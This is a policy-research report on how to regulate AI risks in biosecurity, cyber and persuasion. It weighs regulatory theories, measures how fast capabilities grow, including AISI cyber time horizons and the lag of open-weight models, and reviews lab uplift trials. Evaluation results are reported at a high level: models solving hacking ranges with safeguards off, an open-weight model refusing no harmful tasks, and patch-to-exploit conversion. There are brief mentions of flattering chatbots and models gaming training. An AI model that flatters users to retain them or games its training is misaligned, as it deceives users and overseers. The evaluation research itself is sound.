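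As Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, these before-and-after figures do not control for other influences. They also leave the two-by-two table almost untested, because nobody compared a planning rule with a technical or performance rule for the same hazard. A planning rule may have been better than no rule but worse than another type of rule. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites two later studies in favour of planning rules. Bennear (2007) found less toxic air pollution in states that had adopted planning laws, and Minor and Parrett (2017) linked HACCP rules to a fall in foodborne illness. Neither study shows when planning rules are the best tool.

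### Plans that exist only on paper

A planning duty works only if the firm plans seriously and then acts on the plan. Coglianese and Lazer model these as two decisions. Planning costs C, and carrying out the plan brings the firm a net gain M, which is negative if the measures cost more than they save. The firm learns M only by planning, so it has to decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). Without regulation, it will plan if E(M) is greater than C, and carry out the plan if M turns out to be positive.

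If a firm expects planning to be profitable and the resulting measures would pay for themselves, the government can leave it alone. If planning looks unprofitable but the measures would pay for themselves, a duty to plan is enough, which was the reasoning behind the Massachusetts law. Food processors often meet neither condition, because contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant, so the food rules require them both to plan and to act. Coglianese and Lazer think this last situation is probably the most common.

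Requiring firms to act on what they discover, without also requiring them to plan, can lead them to plan less. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain from planning is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the government requires firms to carry out any useful measure they discover, and the firm also sees a 10% chance of finding a measure that would cost it $2 million and help only the public. The expected gain becomes $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, and the firm stops planning. Similarly, an AI company that must add expensive safeguards whenever it finds a dangerous capability has a reason to test less, unless the law also requires testing.

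The model also suggests that the same duty would need more enforcement in some domains than in others. A developer has its own reasons to stop hackers from stealing its AI model. But a company whose chatbot keeps people talking by flattering them may lose customers if it stops the flattery. M is more likely to be negative for persuasion, so inspectors would have to check what the company did as well as what it planned.

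Coglianese and Crum apply planning duties to AI by comparing a guardrail with a dog's leash. A guardrail is fixed and needs nobody to hold it, but a regulator has to know where to put it, which is hard when the uses of AI keep changing. A ban on using race as an input, for example, may fail because a model can infer much the same information from postcodes. Under a leash approach, a developer would document what a system is for, identify how it might fail, test it and keep monitoring it after release. The leash can be shorter for systems with a bad record or a greater potential for harm. The regulator may even have to approve the plan, in which case the planning duty begins to resemble a licence.

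They also allow fixed rules for well-understood situations, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when someone asks how to hurt themselves. Their position is therefore closer to requiring planning everywhere and fixed rules where possible than to simply choosing leashes over guardrails.

Coglianese and Crum worry most that firms will "go through the motions", producing the required documents without changing much. The food industry's early record justifies the worry. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year and looked at one product line per visit. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, it found significant violations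 in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Salmonella fell over roughly the same period, so either incomplete plans still helped or something else caused much of the fall.

Better audits would help, but they do not remove a central conflict in letting firms write their own plans. Regulators do this because firms know about hazards that an outsider would miss, but the same knowledge lets a firm leave out a hazard that would be expensive to fix, confident that no inspector will spot it. Private auditors can add expertise, but the firm usually pays them, which gives them an incentive to be lenient. In AI, an auditor would also have to judge whether a test had brought out everything a model could do, because a developer that tests half-heartedly can truthfully report that it found nothing.

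Another weakness of planning duties for a whole model is that a plan covering everything a chatbot can do might contain little about any one danger. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that regulation of general-purpose models lacks a shared objective, because their uses present such different risks, and that rules for them are often broad but shallow. Regulators could require separate analyses of biological misuse, cyberattacks and manipulation. The duty would still be uniform, but the regulator would need specialists in each domain to judge the analyses.

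### Calculable, uncertain and disputed risks

Coglianese and Lazer take the goal of a rule as given and ask how to reach it. Klinke and Renn (2002), in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, begin with what makes a risk hard to manage. Some risks are complex, with many interacting causes, but experts can still estimate the likely harm and its probability. Others are so uncertain that experts cannot give useful probabilities. Others are ambiguous, because people disagree about what the facts mean or how much harm is tolerable.

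Klinke and Renn favour expert assessment and standards for calculable risks, such as those of a large dam. For deep uncertainty, they favour precaution, which means proceeding in small steps, keeping the activity contained so that it remains reversible, and watching for early signs of harm. Long-lived chemicals that spread through the environment are a typical case, because cleaning them up may be impossible by the time the damage shows. Where values are in dispute, the people affected should help decide what counts as harm and what trade-offs to accept.

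As a first guess, standards seem to suit cyber risks, precaution biosecurity risks, and deliberation persuasion risks. Security teams can learn from long records of attacks, whereas biological attacks have been too rare to supply reliable odds. But past cyberattacks are a less useful guide if AI changes what attackers can do, so rapid change can turn a calculable risk into an uncertain one. Biosecurity also has calculable parts, such as the error rate of a DNA screening program.

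Klinke and Renn's scheme is most useful for persuasion, where it exposes a gap in the case for planning duties. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government understands its social objective in general terms, even if it cannot measure progress well. Food regulators could tell processors to prevent illness, but a regulator who told AI companies to prevent manipulation would receive plans based on incompatible definitions and have no good grounds for rejecting any of them. For political persuasion, at least, the public would have to deliberate on the objective before regulators imposed a planning duty. Regulators could impose one for voice-cloning scams without that deliberation.

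Each strategy has drawbacks that the scheme does not resolve. Deliberation is slow, so a group might spend two years agreeing on rules for a kind of chatbot that people have stopped using by the time it finishes. Precaution has no obvious stopping point, because more testing could always reveal something new. It can also do harm if a rule that keeps biological knowledge from attackers slows down vaccine designers.

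### Acting early or waiting to learn

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the timing problem now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is young, governments can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and industries depend on it, and change is slow and expensive.

How quickly a government loses control depends partly on how a company distributes its technology. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add restrictions or withdraw the model after a problem appears, though customers who have built products on it will object. A company loses much of that control as soon as it releases a model's weights. The dilemma is therefore harsher for open-weight models than for company-hosted models with the same capabilities.

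Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that people cite Collingridge more often than they read him closely. He recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. By this standard, a small trial is better than a national system, and a technology with several suppliers is better than one that locks everybody in. To follow this advice, a government needs to keep alternatives available, but it does not need to predict the harm.

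Waiting can be more dangerous when harm spreads. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic, in which border closures work best early, when officials know least. They argue that the case for strong intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates, because by then the intervention may no longer work. This argument is sound for harms that multiply and then escape control, but less persuasive for harms that grow slowly or that a company can stop by changing a product. A regulator acting early may not know which kind of harm is coming.

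Kolt and colleagues' second recommendation is to make rules adaptive, so that they change as regulators learn. The simplest method is planned revision, where a rule has a set review date or expires unless lawmakers renew it. A rule can also change when specified evidence arrives, or allow changes within agreed limits, as with the change plans that some medical regulators accept for AI devices. Kolt and colleagues found that all four of the prominent AI frameworks they examined could be revised in some way. For example, a US standards agency's framework is a "living document", and parts of the EU's AI Act can be amended. But the frameworks did not specify what information should trigger a revision. It is unclear, for instance, what evidence would lead the EU to add a use to its list of high-risk systems or remove one.

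Kolt and colleagues think this vagueness may be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. That is fair, but vagueness also lets a regulator ignore bad news. And if officials can change a rule quickly, they can often abolish it quickly too. In January 2025, a new president revoked one of the four frameworks, a US executive order issued in October 2023.

Frequent revision also costs money. Suppose each revision costs firms and the regulator K in total, and that the annual loss from an outdated rule grows by g for every year since the last revision. If the regulator revises every T years, the average cost per year is

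K/T + gT/2

The first term is the cost of revising, and the second is the average loss from being out of date. The total is lowest when T = √(2K/g). With K at $8 million and g at $1 million, the best interval is four years. If the domain changes so fast that g is $16 million, the best interval is one year, at an average cost of $16 million a year. Keeping the four-year schedule at that rate would cost $34 million a year.

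So a domain that loses value 16 times as fast needs revisions only four times as often, because revisions have costs of their own. The formula assumes that losses grow smoothly and that money can make up for them. These assumptions may be tolerable for ordinary cybercrime, but they fail for an epidemic. The formula also treats K as fixed, although large AI companies can probably adapt to a rewritten rule more easily than an academic group that maintains a biological tool. Firms that expect a rule to change next year may also put off investing in compliance this year.

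Planning duties avoid part of K because a firm can update its plan without a change to the legal text. But they shift some of the burden to whoever checks the plans, so they help in a fast-moving domain only if inspectors can keep up. Coglianese and Lazer describe two large US meat inspection offices where officials thought they might need up to five more years to review every existing plan. With such a backlog, firms either keep outdated plans while they wait or change their plans and work for years without a review. Five years would cover many generations of AI models.

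### When courts can do the work

A liability rule avoids much of the timing problem because nobody has to specify precautions in advance. A company that expects to pay for harm can update its precautions whenever it learns something new. Shavell weighs two weaknesses of liability, that defendants may be unable to pay or may escape a lawsuit, against two possible advantages. Companies may know more than regulators about the risks and remedies, and running a regulatory system may cost much more than handling occasional lawsuits.

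A company's inability to pay for all the harm it causes matters most for biosecurity. For example, if $20 million of safeguards would remove a yearly one-in-1,000 chance of an outbreak that does $100 billion of damage, they would prevent an expected $100 million of harm a year, so society should want them. But a company with $5 billion in assets can lose only $5 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. If it cares only about money, it will not buy the safeguards. Raising the damages it owes would not change this, because it cannot pay more than it owns. Compulsory insurance could help, though an insurer would have to price a risk that experts cannot estimate well.

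A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit is easier to correct for, provided the developer can pay larger damages. Suppose $3 million of security work would prevent $10 million of expected damage from cyberattacks, but victims can prove the developer's fault only one time in five. The developer expects to pay only $2 million, so it skips the work. A court could restore the incentive by awarding five times the damage in the cases that succeed.

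This correction fails when nobody sues. If a chatbot does $2 of harm to each of ten million people, the total harm is $20 million, but no single user has a reason to sue. A group action could pool the claims, but its members would have to show that the chatbot had influenced them. Most people in the experiment with slanted writing suggestions did not notice the slant. Some effects of persuasion also have no individual victim. If manipulation changes an election result, compensating individual voters would not repair it.

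The domains also differ in who knows more about the risk. Software companies probably understand the weaknesses in their own products better than any agency does, which favours liability in cyber. In biosecurity, governments keep some of the relevant knowledge secret, so an AI company may not know which capability to worry about. Shavell's factors therefore favour advance regulation more strongly for biosecurity than for cyber, even before considering the size of the harm.

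### Fast change against irreversible harm

Fast change and irreversible harm call for different kinds of rules. Coglianese and Lazer's framework favours flexible duties when a domain changes quickly, because a fixed rule will soon be wrong. Klinke and Renn's precaution favours early, strict limits when harm is irreversible, because a regulator can't undo the harm if a rule proves too lenient. Collingridge's remedy of keeping decisions correctable can support either approach, since flexible rules are easy to change and strict limits prevent harm that can't be corrected later.

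Whether a powerful model is worth testing before release can depend on whether the release can be reversed, even if the danger and its probability stay the same. In a hypothetical case, a company could release a model now or test it for a year. Testing would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits. There is a 2% chance that the model would enable a $100 billion catastrophe and that testing would reveal this. If the release is irreversible, testing saves an expected $2 billion and is worth the delay. If the company can withdraw the model after the first signs of trouble, when only 5% of the damage has occurred, testing saves an expected $100 million, less than the cost of the delay.

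This suggests strict limits on the irreversible step and flexible duties for the rest. For an open-weight model, the irreversible step is publishing the weights. For a biological attack, it is releasing the pathogen, so strict controls should apply earlier, for example to DNA orders and to a model's most dangerous capabilities. Most cyberattacks do damage that money and time can repair, but an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill. A single domain can therefore include both reversible and irreversible harm, which is a reason not to match each domain to a single tool.

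One weakness of the compromise is that nobody knows whether the 2% in the example should be 0.02% or 20%, and the answer would reverse the decision. Another is that strict limits can outlast their purpose. Companies that have paid to comply may defend a rule that keeps competitors out, and an official who relaxes it will take the blame for the next accident. The rule, like the technology in Collingridge's dilemma, may then be hard to change by the time its faults are clear. An expiry date would help, but a company might wait for it instead of making its model safer.

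If a single planning duty works equally well in all three domains, Coglianese and Crum could explain this by the fact that each firm adapts its plan to its own risks. Klinke and Renn, however, would expect the same duty to do badly in persuasion until people agree on an objective. Evidence about persuasion should therefore be especially useful for choosing between the two views.

The table applies each theory to the three domains. Most entries are inferences from general theories, and all are predictions to test against the evidence.

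| Theory | Biosecurity | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coglianese and Lazer: similarity of firms and cost of measurement | Technical or performance rules work for DNA screening; planning duties work better for AI developers | Technical rules date quickly; planning duties last longer, with performance rules for measurable parts such as patching speed | Numerical targets fail; planning duties work only if regulators can state an objective |
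| Coglianese and Crum: planning duties with audits | A planning duty works, with some fixed rules for well-understood dangers | The same duty works, and its advantage over fixed rules is large | The same duty works if auditors check that firms act on their plans |
| Klinke and Renn: type of ignorance | Precaution prevents more harm than waiting for reliable odds | Expert standards work where past attacks remain a good guide | Rules fail without public agreement on what counts as manipulation |
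| Collingridge's dilemma and adaptive rules | Early limits on irreversible steps do better than later correction | Frequent revision pays for itself | Small trials and reversible rules do better than one early, permanent rule |
| Shavell: liability against advance regulation | Liability alone leads to too little care | Liability works for losses that victims can prove and defendants can pay | Liability works for some scams and fails for diffuse influence |

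## Measuring how fast and how coherently the three fields develop

Theories of regulation give different advice depending on how fast a domain changes and how much its experts agree, so applying them requires measuring both. The most direct way would be to repeat Bonaccorsi's comparison of computer science and physics, this time for research on AI biosecurity, cyber and persuasion. The nearest studies instead count papers on AI safety as a whole, compare technical branches of AI, or catalogue tests. Government institutes and research groups separately track what models can do, but so far their work gives a usable rate of change only for cyber.

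### The missing comparison

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the most similar method in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They compared five branches of AI, including computer vision and language processing, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. After interviewing computer scientists, they chose 12 indicators of impact, collaboration and authorship, and tracked them over five-year periods. The branches differed a good deal. For example, companies drove much of the research on web search, while their collaboration in machine learning shrank.

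A similar study of the three risk domains would have to look beyond AI conferences, because much of the relevant work appears in biology and psychology journals, preprints and company reports. Specialists would have to pick out the papers that belong to each domain. Researchers could then draw random samples of equal size from each domain and year, and calculate growth, new vocabulary, concentration and persistence. Using equal samples would avoid the sample-size problem in Bonaccorsi's word counts.

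They would also need to record what each paper measured, since two persuasion researchers can both write "manipulation" and mean different things. A simple indicator would be the share of pairs of studies with directly comparable results. If 100 studies all used one measure, every pair would be comparable, but if they were split evenly among ten measures, only about 9% would be.

### What AI safety researchers publish

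*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. AI safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Silva and Oduro did the count to find out whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and found that none of the safety papers' abstracts named these communities.

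The topics of safety papers also changed. The share about understanding how models work fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the share about attacking, defending, testing or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Abstract theory about how artificial agents behave fell from 18% to under 1%. There were only 34 safety papers in 2020, however, so 18% is six papers. About eight theory papers were published in 2025, and their share fell because work on chatbots grew much faster.

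Silva and Oduro's count is weak evidence about coherence in the three risk domains because it barely covers them. Of the 2,182 safety papers it includes across all six years, one is mainly about biological risk and 11 are about tests for dangerous capabilities. It has no category for cyber or persuasion, and it places 187 papers on misinformation under ethics. The low count for biology probably reflects where biosecurity researchers publish as much as how many there are, because Silva and Oduro left out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports.

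The totals also depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition centred on highly capable models. They checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and only 27% met it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used an even broader definition than Roytburg and Miller. They reviewed 383 papers published up to November 2023, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which Silva and Oduro would mostly have classed as reliability. Disagreement about what "AI safety" covers is a mild form of incoherence, but it makes any growth rate for the field hard to interpret.

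Strauss, Moure and colleagues provide better evidence on persuasion in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six US universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They then used keyword searches to find papers on high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. When they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, these topics made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

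The "behavioural" group, which includes persuasion, contained just six company papers and 16 university papers. Each was about 0.4% of the total, because the companies published fewer papers overall. Commercial motives alone therefore can't explain the neglect of the topic. The difference was larger for misinformation, which made up about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers.

The behavioural keywords also cover flattery, addictive design and models that game their training, so some of those 22 papers may have nothing to do with persuasion. The search would also miss a paper that used only the word "manipulation". The count is unreliable, but the true number would have to be many times higher than 22 for persuasion to look well studied at these institutions.

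Growth in the parent disciplines is a rough substitute for the missing domain figures. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, yearly publications grew by 72% in computing, 25% in the biological sciences and 20% in psychology between 2019 and 2024. By this measure cyber would be the fastest domain, but publication counts can mislead. Nearly all the growth in biology came before 2022, and output then rose by only 2% in three years. A surge of money and attention during the pandemic probably explains this pattern, and the later slowdown in publications doesn't mean that biological capabilities stopped advancing.

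### Many tests, few common measures

Researchers studying the same question can still measure it in incompatible ways. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring models) released between 2018 and 2026. Only seven had become widely used reference tests. New releases peaked at 57 in 2023 and then declined. Most of the benchmarks (165) work only in English.

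The catalogue records how each benchmark calculates its scores, and many familiar names, such as "attack success rate", cover several different calculations. Suppose a tester tries ten methods of getting a model to answer a harmful request, ten times each, and each method works once. The success rate is 10% if the tester counts attempts, but 100% if the tester counts methods that ever worked. Solanke found both kinds of count, along with others that grade how serious the harmful answer was or how much a defence reduced the rate.

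Refusal rates have a similar problem, because some benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests and others penalise it for refusing harmless ones. One test, NESSiE, addresses this by measuring how often a model both withholds forbidden information and supplies permitted information in a matched pair of tasks. A model that scores 80% on each task could score anywhere from 60% to 80% on the pair. A rule requiring "80% safety" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the test and the scoring formula.

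Solanke also classifies the code repositories of 137 benchmarks as stale. A finished test may need no more changes, but old AI tests tend to lose value as models improve and as the answers leak into training data.

The catalogue does not compare biosecurity, cyber and persuasion, and Solanke acknowledges that a systematic count of conflicting metrics still needs to be done. But it weakens one assumption behind the matching claim, that the three fields differ in coherence. If inconsistent measurement is common throughout AI safety, they may differ less than their reputations suggest, and regulators would have trouble with numerical targets in all of them.

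### The cyber trend

The best-documented capability trend comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, testers give models self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and estimate how long each task would take a human expert. They then calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

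In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

Other groups have found similar rates. AISI puts the doubling time for software engineering tasks at 4.2 months since late 2024, using data from the research organisation METR. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive cyber skills with help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's doubling time as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully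 independent because all three groups measure models against human working time. Epoch AI, a research group, instead combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

The AISI figures have several weaknesses. The testers timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), which restricts how well the newest models can perform.

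Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. This is a problem for regulators because the measurement fails just when capability is growing fastest.

Harder tests have not stayed unsolved for long either. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, including one named Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched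 off. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. These results show rapid progress, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

### Biology and persuasion lack a comparable trend

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every domain it tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. The available biology results show how capable models are, but not how fast they are changing. The news site DIGIT, summarising AISI's findings, reports that models outperform PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work. To measure the rate of change, testers would need results from several dates on one scale that still had room for higher scores, and a knowledge test on which models already outperform experts has little room left.

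A biological time horizon might be possible for planning and troubleshooting, where an expert's working time is a reasonable measure. It would be less informative about growing or releasing a pathogen, because laboratory waiting times depend on cells and equipment. Repeated uplift trials would come closer to measuring the real danger, but they take so long that developers may replace the models being tested before a trial ends.

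Persuasion has a more basic problem, which is that its measured effect cannot double indefinitely. AISI has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and researchers could repeat the same design with each new generation of models. But an effect of 10 percentage points can double only three times, to 80, before another doubling would exceed 100. The effect also depends on the audience. If people grow warier of chatbots while chatbots grow more skilled, the measured effect could stay flat even though the capability had changed.

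General measures of AI progress are a poor substitute for measuring each field directly. Epoch AI's overall capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training. The faster rise makes it likely that biological knowledge and persuasive skill have also improved, but it does not show how quickly, and a steady rise in points has no constant doubling time.

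### How long before anyone can download the capability

The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones also matters to rule-makers, because a capability becomes much harder to control once it appears in an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures this delay by matching each open-weight model to the earlier closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on short hacking tasks and one almost seven months old on the cyber ranges. AISI had found a delay of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

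Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of six to seven months for the delay in cyber as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3. The gap may not have widened since the summer, because the two groups use different tests and their ranges overlap. A delay measured in months also grows when a closed model leaps ahead, as Mythos Preview did, even if open-weight developers keep improving at the same speed.

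How GLM-5.2 compares with other models depends on the kind of task. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found it roughly equal overall to a model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On a software test that CAISI created itself, and that no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6, although it had matched that model on AISI's short hacking tasks.

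Some evidence suggests a short delay in biology too. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Cost may matter as much as skill. A full attempt at a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

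The delay before open-weight models match closed ones sets a deadline for oversight. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous cyber skill just after legislators revise a rule, and the next revision is two years away. If open-weight models catch up in six or seven months, anyone could use the skill without safeguards for about a year and a half before the rule changes.

### Calculating the rule lag

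If a capability doubles every d months and a rule goes T months between revisions, the capability grows over that time by a factor of

2^(T/d)

With d = 8 and T = 24, the factor is 2³ = 8. The measured rates give the following results.

| Measured trend | Doubling time (months) | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, AISI's November 2025 estimate | 8 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
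| Cyber, AISI's February 2026 estimate | 4.7 | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| Cyber, Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |
| Cyber, Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| Software engineering, METR data, since late 2024 | 4.2 | 7.2 times | 53 times |

If the length of tasks that models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow from 16 minutes when officials write a rule to nine hours when they revise it two years later.

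The result is very sensitive to d. In November 2025, officials using AISI's estimate to plan a revision in two years would have expected capability to grow eightfold by then. Three months later, the new estimate implied 34-fold growth. Even the range from 4.1 to 5.0 months gives 28-fold to 58-fold growth over two years. A fixed revision date is therefore risky in cyber, however carefully officials choose it. A rule that requires a review whenever a test result crosses a set level would depend less on the forecast.

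The formula also shows how often officials must revise a rule. To keep growth between revisions below a factor F, they must revise it at least every d × log₂F months. For a factor of four, that means every 16 months at the older AISI rate and every 9.4 months at the newer one. The count should start when the drafters gather their evidence rather than when the rule takes effect. If drafting takes a year and the rule then stays in force for two years, T = 36, and growth at the 4.7-month rate is about 200-fold.

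Official advice is already becoming outdated at roughly this speed. In December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the publication describes cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

However, a 34-fold increase in task length does not imply a 34-fold increase in harm. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may make no difference to an attacker, while another doubling might be enough for a complete break-in. AISI's early cyber ranges also lacked defenders who could notice the attack and respond. Some rules hardly need updating as models improve. A duty to keep tested backups makes sense whether the intruder is a person or a model, whereas a list of approved defences may be out of date within a year.

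No similar calculation is possible yet for biosecurity or persuasion. Borrowing the cyber rate would give a precise-looking answer with nothing behind it.

### Rating pace and coherence

The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence. Strictly speaking, pace also includes changes in methods and threats, but almost all the measurements are of model capability.

| Domain | Pace | Confidence | Coherence | Confidence |
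|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Very fast | High for the direction, medium for the rate | Medium | Medium |
| Biosecurity | Fast for model knowledge, unknown for the threat as a whole | Low | Medium | Low |
| Persuasion | Unknown | No basis for a rating | Low | Medium |

Cyber gets a medium rating for coherence because several groups now measure models against the time experts need for the same tasks, and they get similar results. They still use different success thresholds and token limits, and they have to keep replacing their tests. Biosecurity researchers largely agree that the question is uplift, but they don't yet share a way to measure it, and the best evidence may not be public.

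Secrecy affects both ratings. Governments hold back work on biological threats and on their own hacking abilities. Companies withhold research too, and Strauss and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. Secret cyber work could be more advanced than published work. In biosecurity, secret findings might settle arguments that look open from outside, or reveal disagreements that don't appear in public papers, so it's unclear whether the rating is too high or too low.

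Persuasion rates low on coherence mainly because researchers still lack an agreed definition of manipulation and comparable units. The scarcity of papers is weak evidence of low coherence, since a small field can be coherent. Companies also hold the most useful data, records of how people respond to their chatbots over weeks and months, which outside researchers seldom see.

The ratings only partly support the matching claim. Cyber is clearly developing fast enough for slow rule revision to cause problems, but nobody has shown that it is developing faster than biosecurity, because the two haven't been measured on the same scale. A regulator who kept biosecurity rules in force longer than cyber rules would therefore have no measurement to justify the difference.

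## Controlled experiments on the risks and on safeguards

A model's test scores show what it can do, but not how much difference it makes to the person using it. Someone with an excellent chatbot may still fail at a task, and someone with an ordinary search engine may have managed it anyway. To find out what AI adds, researchers can give everyone the same task, let chance decide who gets AI help, and compare the two groups. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

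U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If 10% of people complete a task without AI and 20% complete it with AI, U is 2. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the AI on its own, because otherwise a person who just copies the model's answer would seem skilled at working with AI. When they reviewed tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, they found small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods that prevent meaningful comparison.

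### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model how a virus is made from a known genetic sequence. They used a non-dangerous virus that researchers commonly use to deliver genes. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no teacher, and the people assessing their samples did not know who had used AI.

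The main question was whether participants could complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). U was therefore 0.79, which, taken literally, means AI made success slightly less likely. But one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

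With so few successes, the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. A trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

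The same interval is more reassuring about large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give U = 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial might need to detect, and 5 is well outside the interval. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not make these novices five times as likely to succeed, but only weak evidence against a doubling. How reassuring that is depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success would do.

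Some of the other results favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

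The trial could overstate or understate the danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But they had only eight weeks, and the rules barred them from asking other people for help or studying at home. They were also all novices, and someone with a biology degree might get more out of the same chatbot by asking better questions and noticing wrong answers.

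### Why newer models may do better

The low success rates have two possible explanations. Laboratory work may depend on practical skill that nobody can learn from text, in which case better chatbots will not help much. Or the chatbots may have given bad advice, in which case better ones probably will help.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) searched the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for bad advice. It concentrated on the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing anything by hand. A chatbot ought to be good at this step, because it involves only reading and comparing sequences. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used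 both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 people completed the task.

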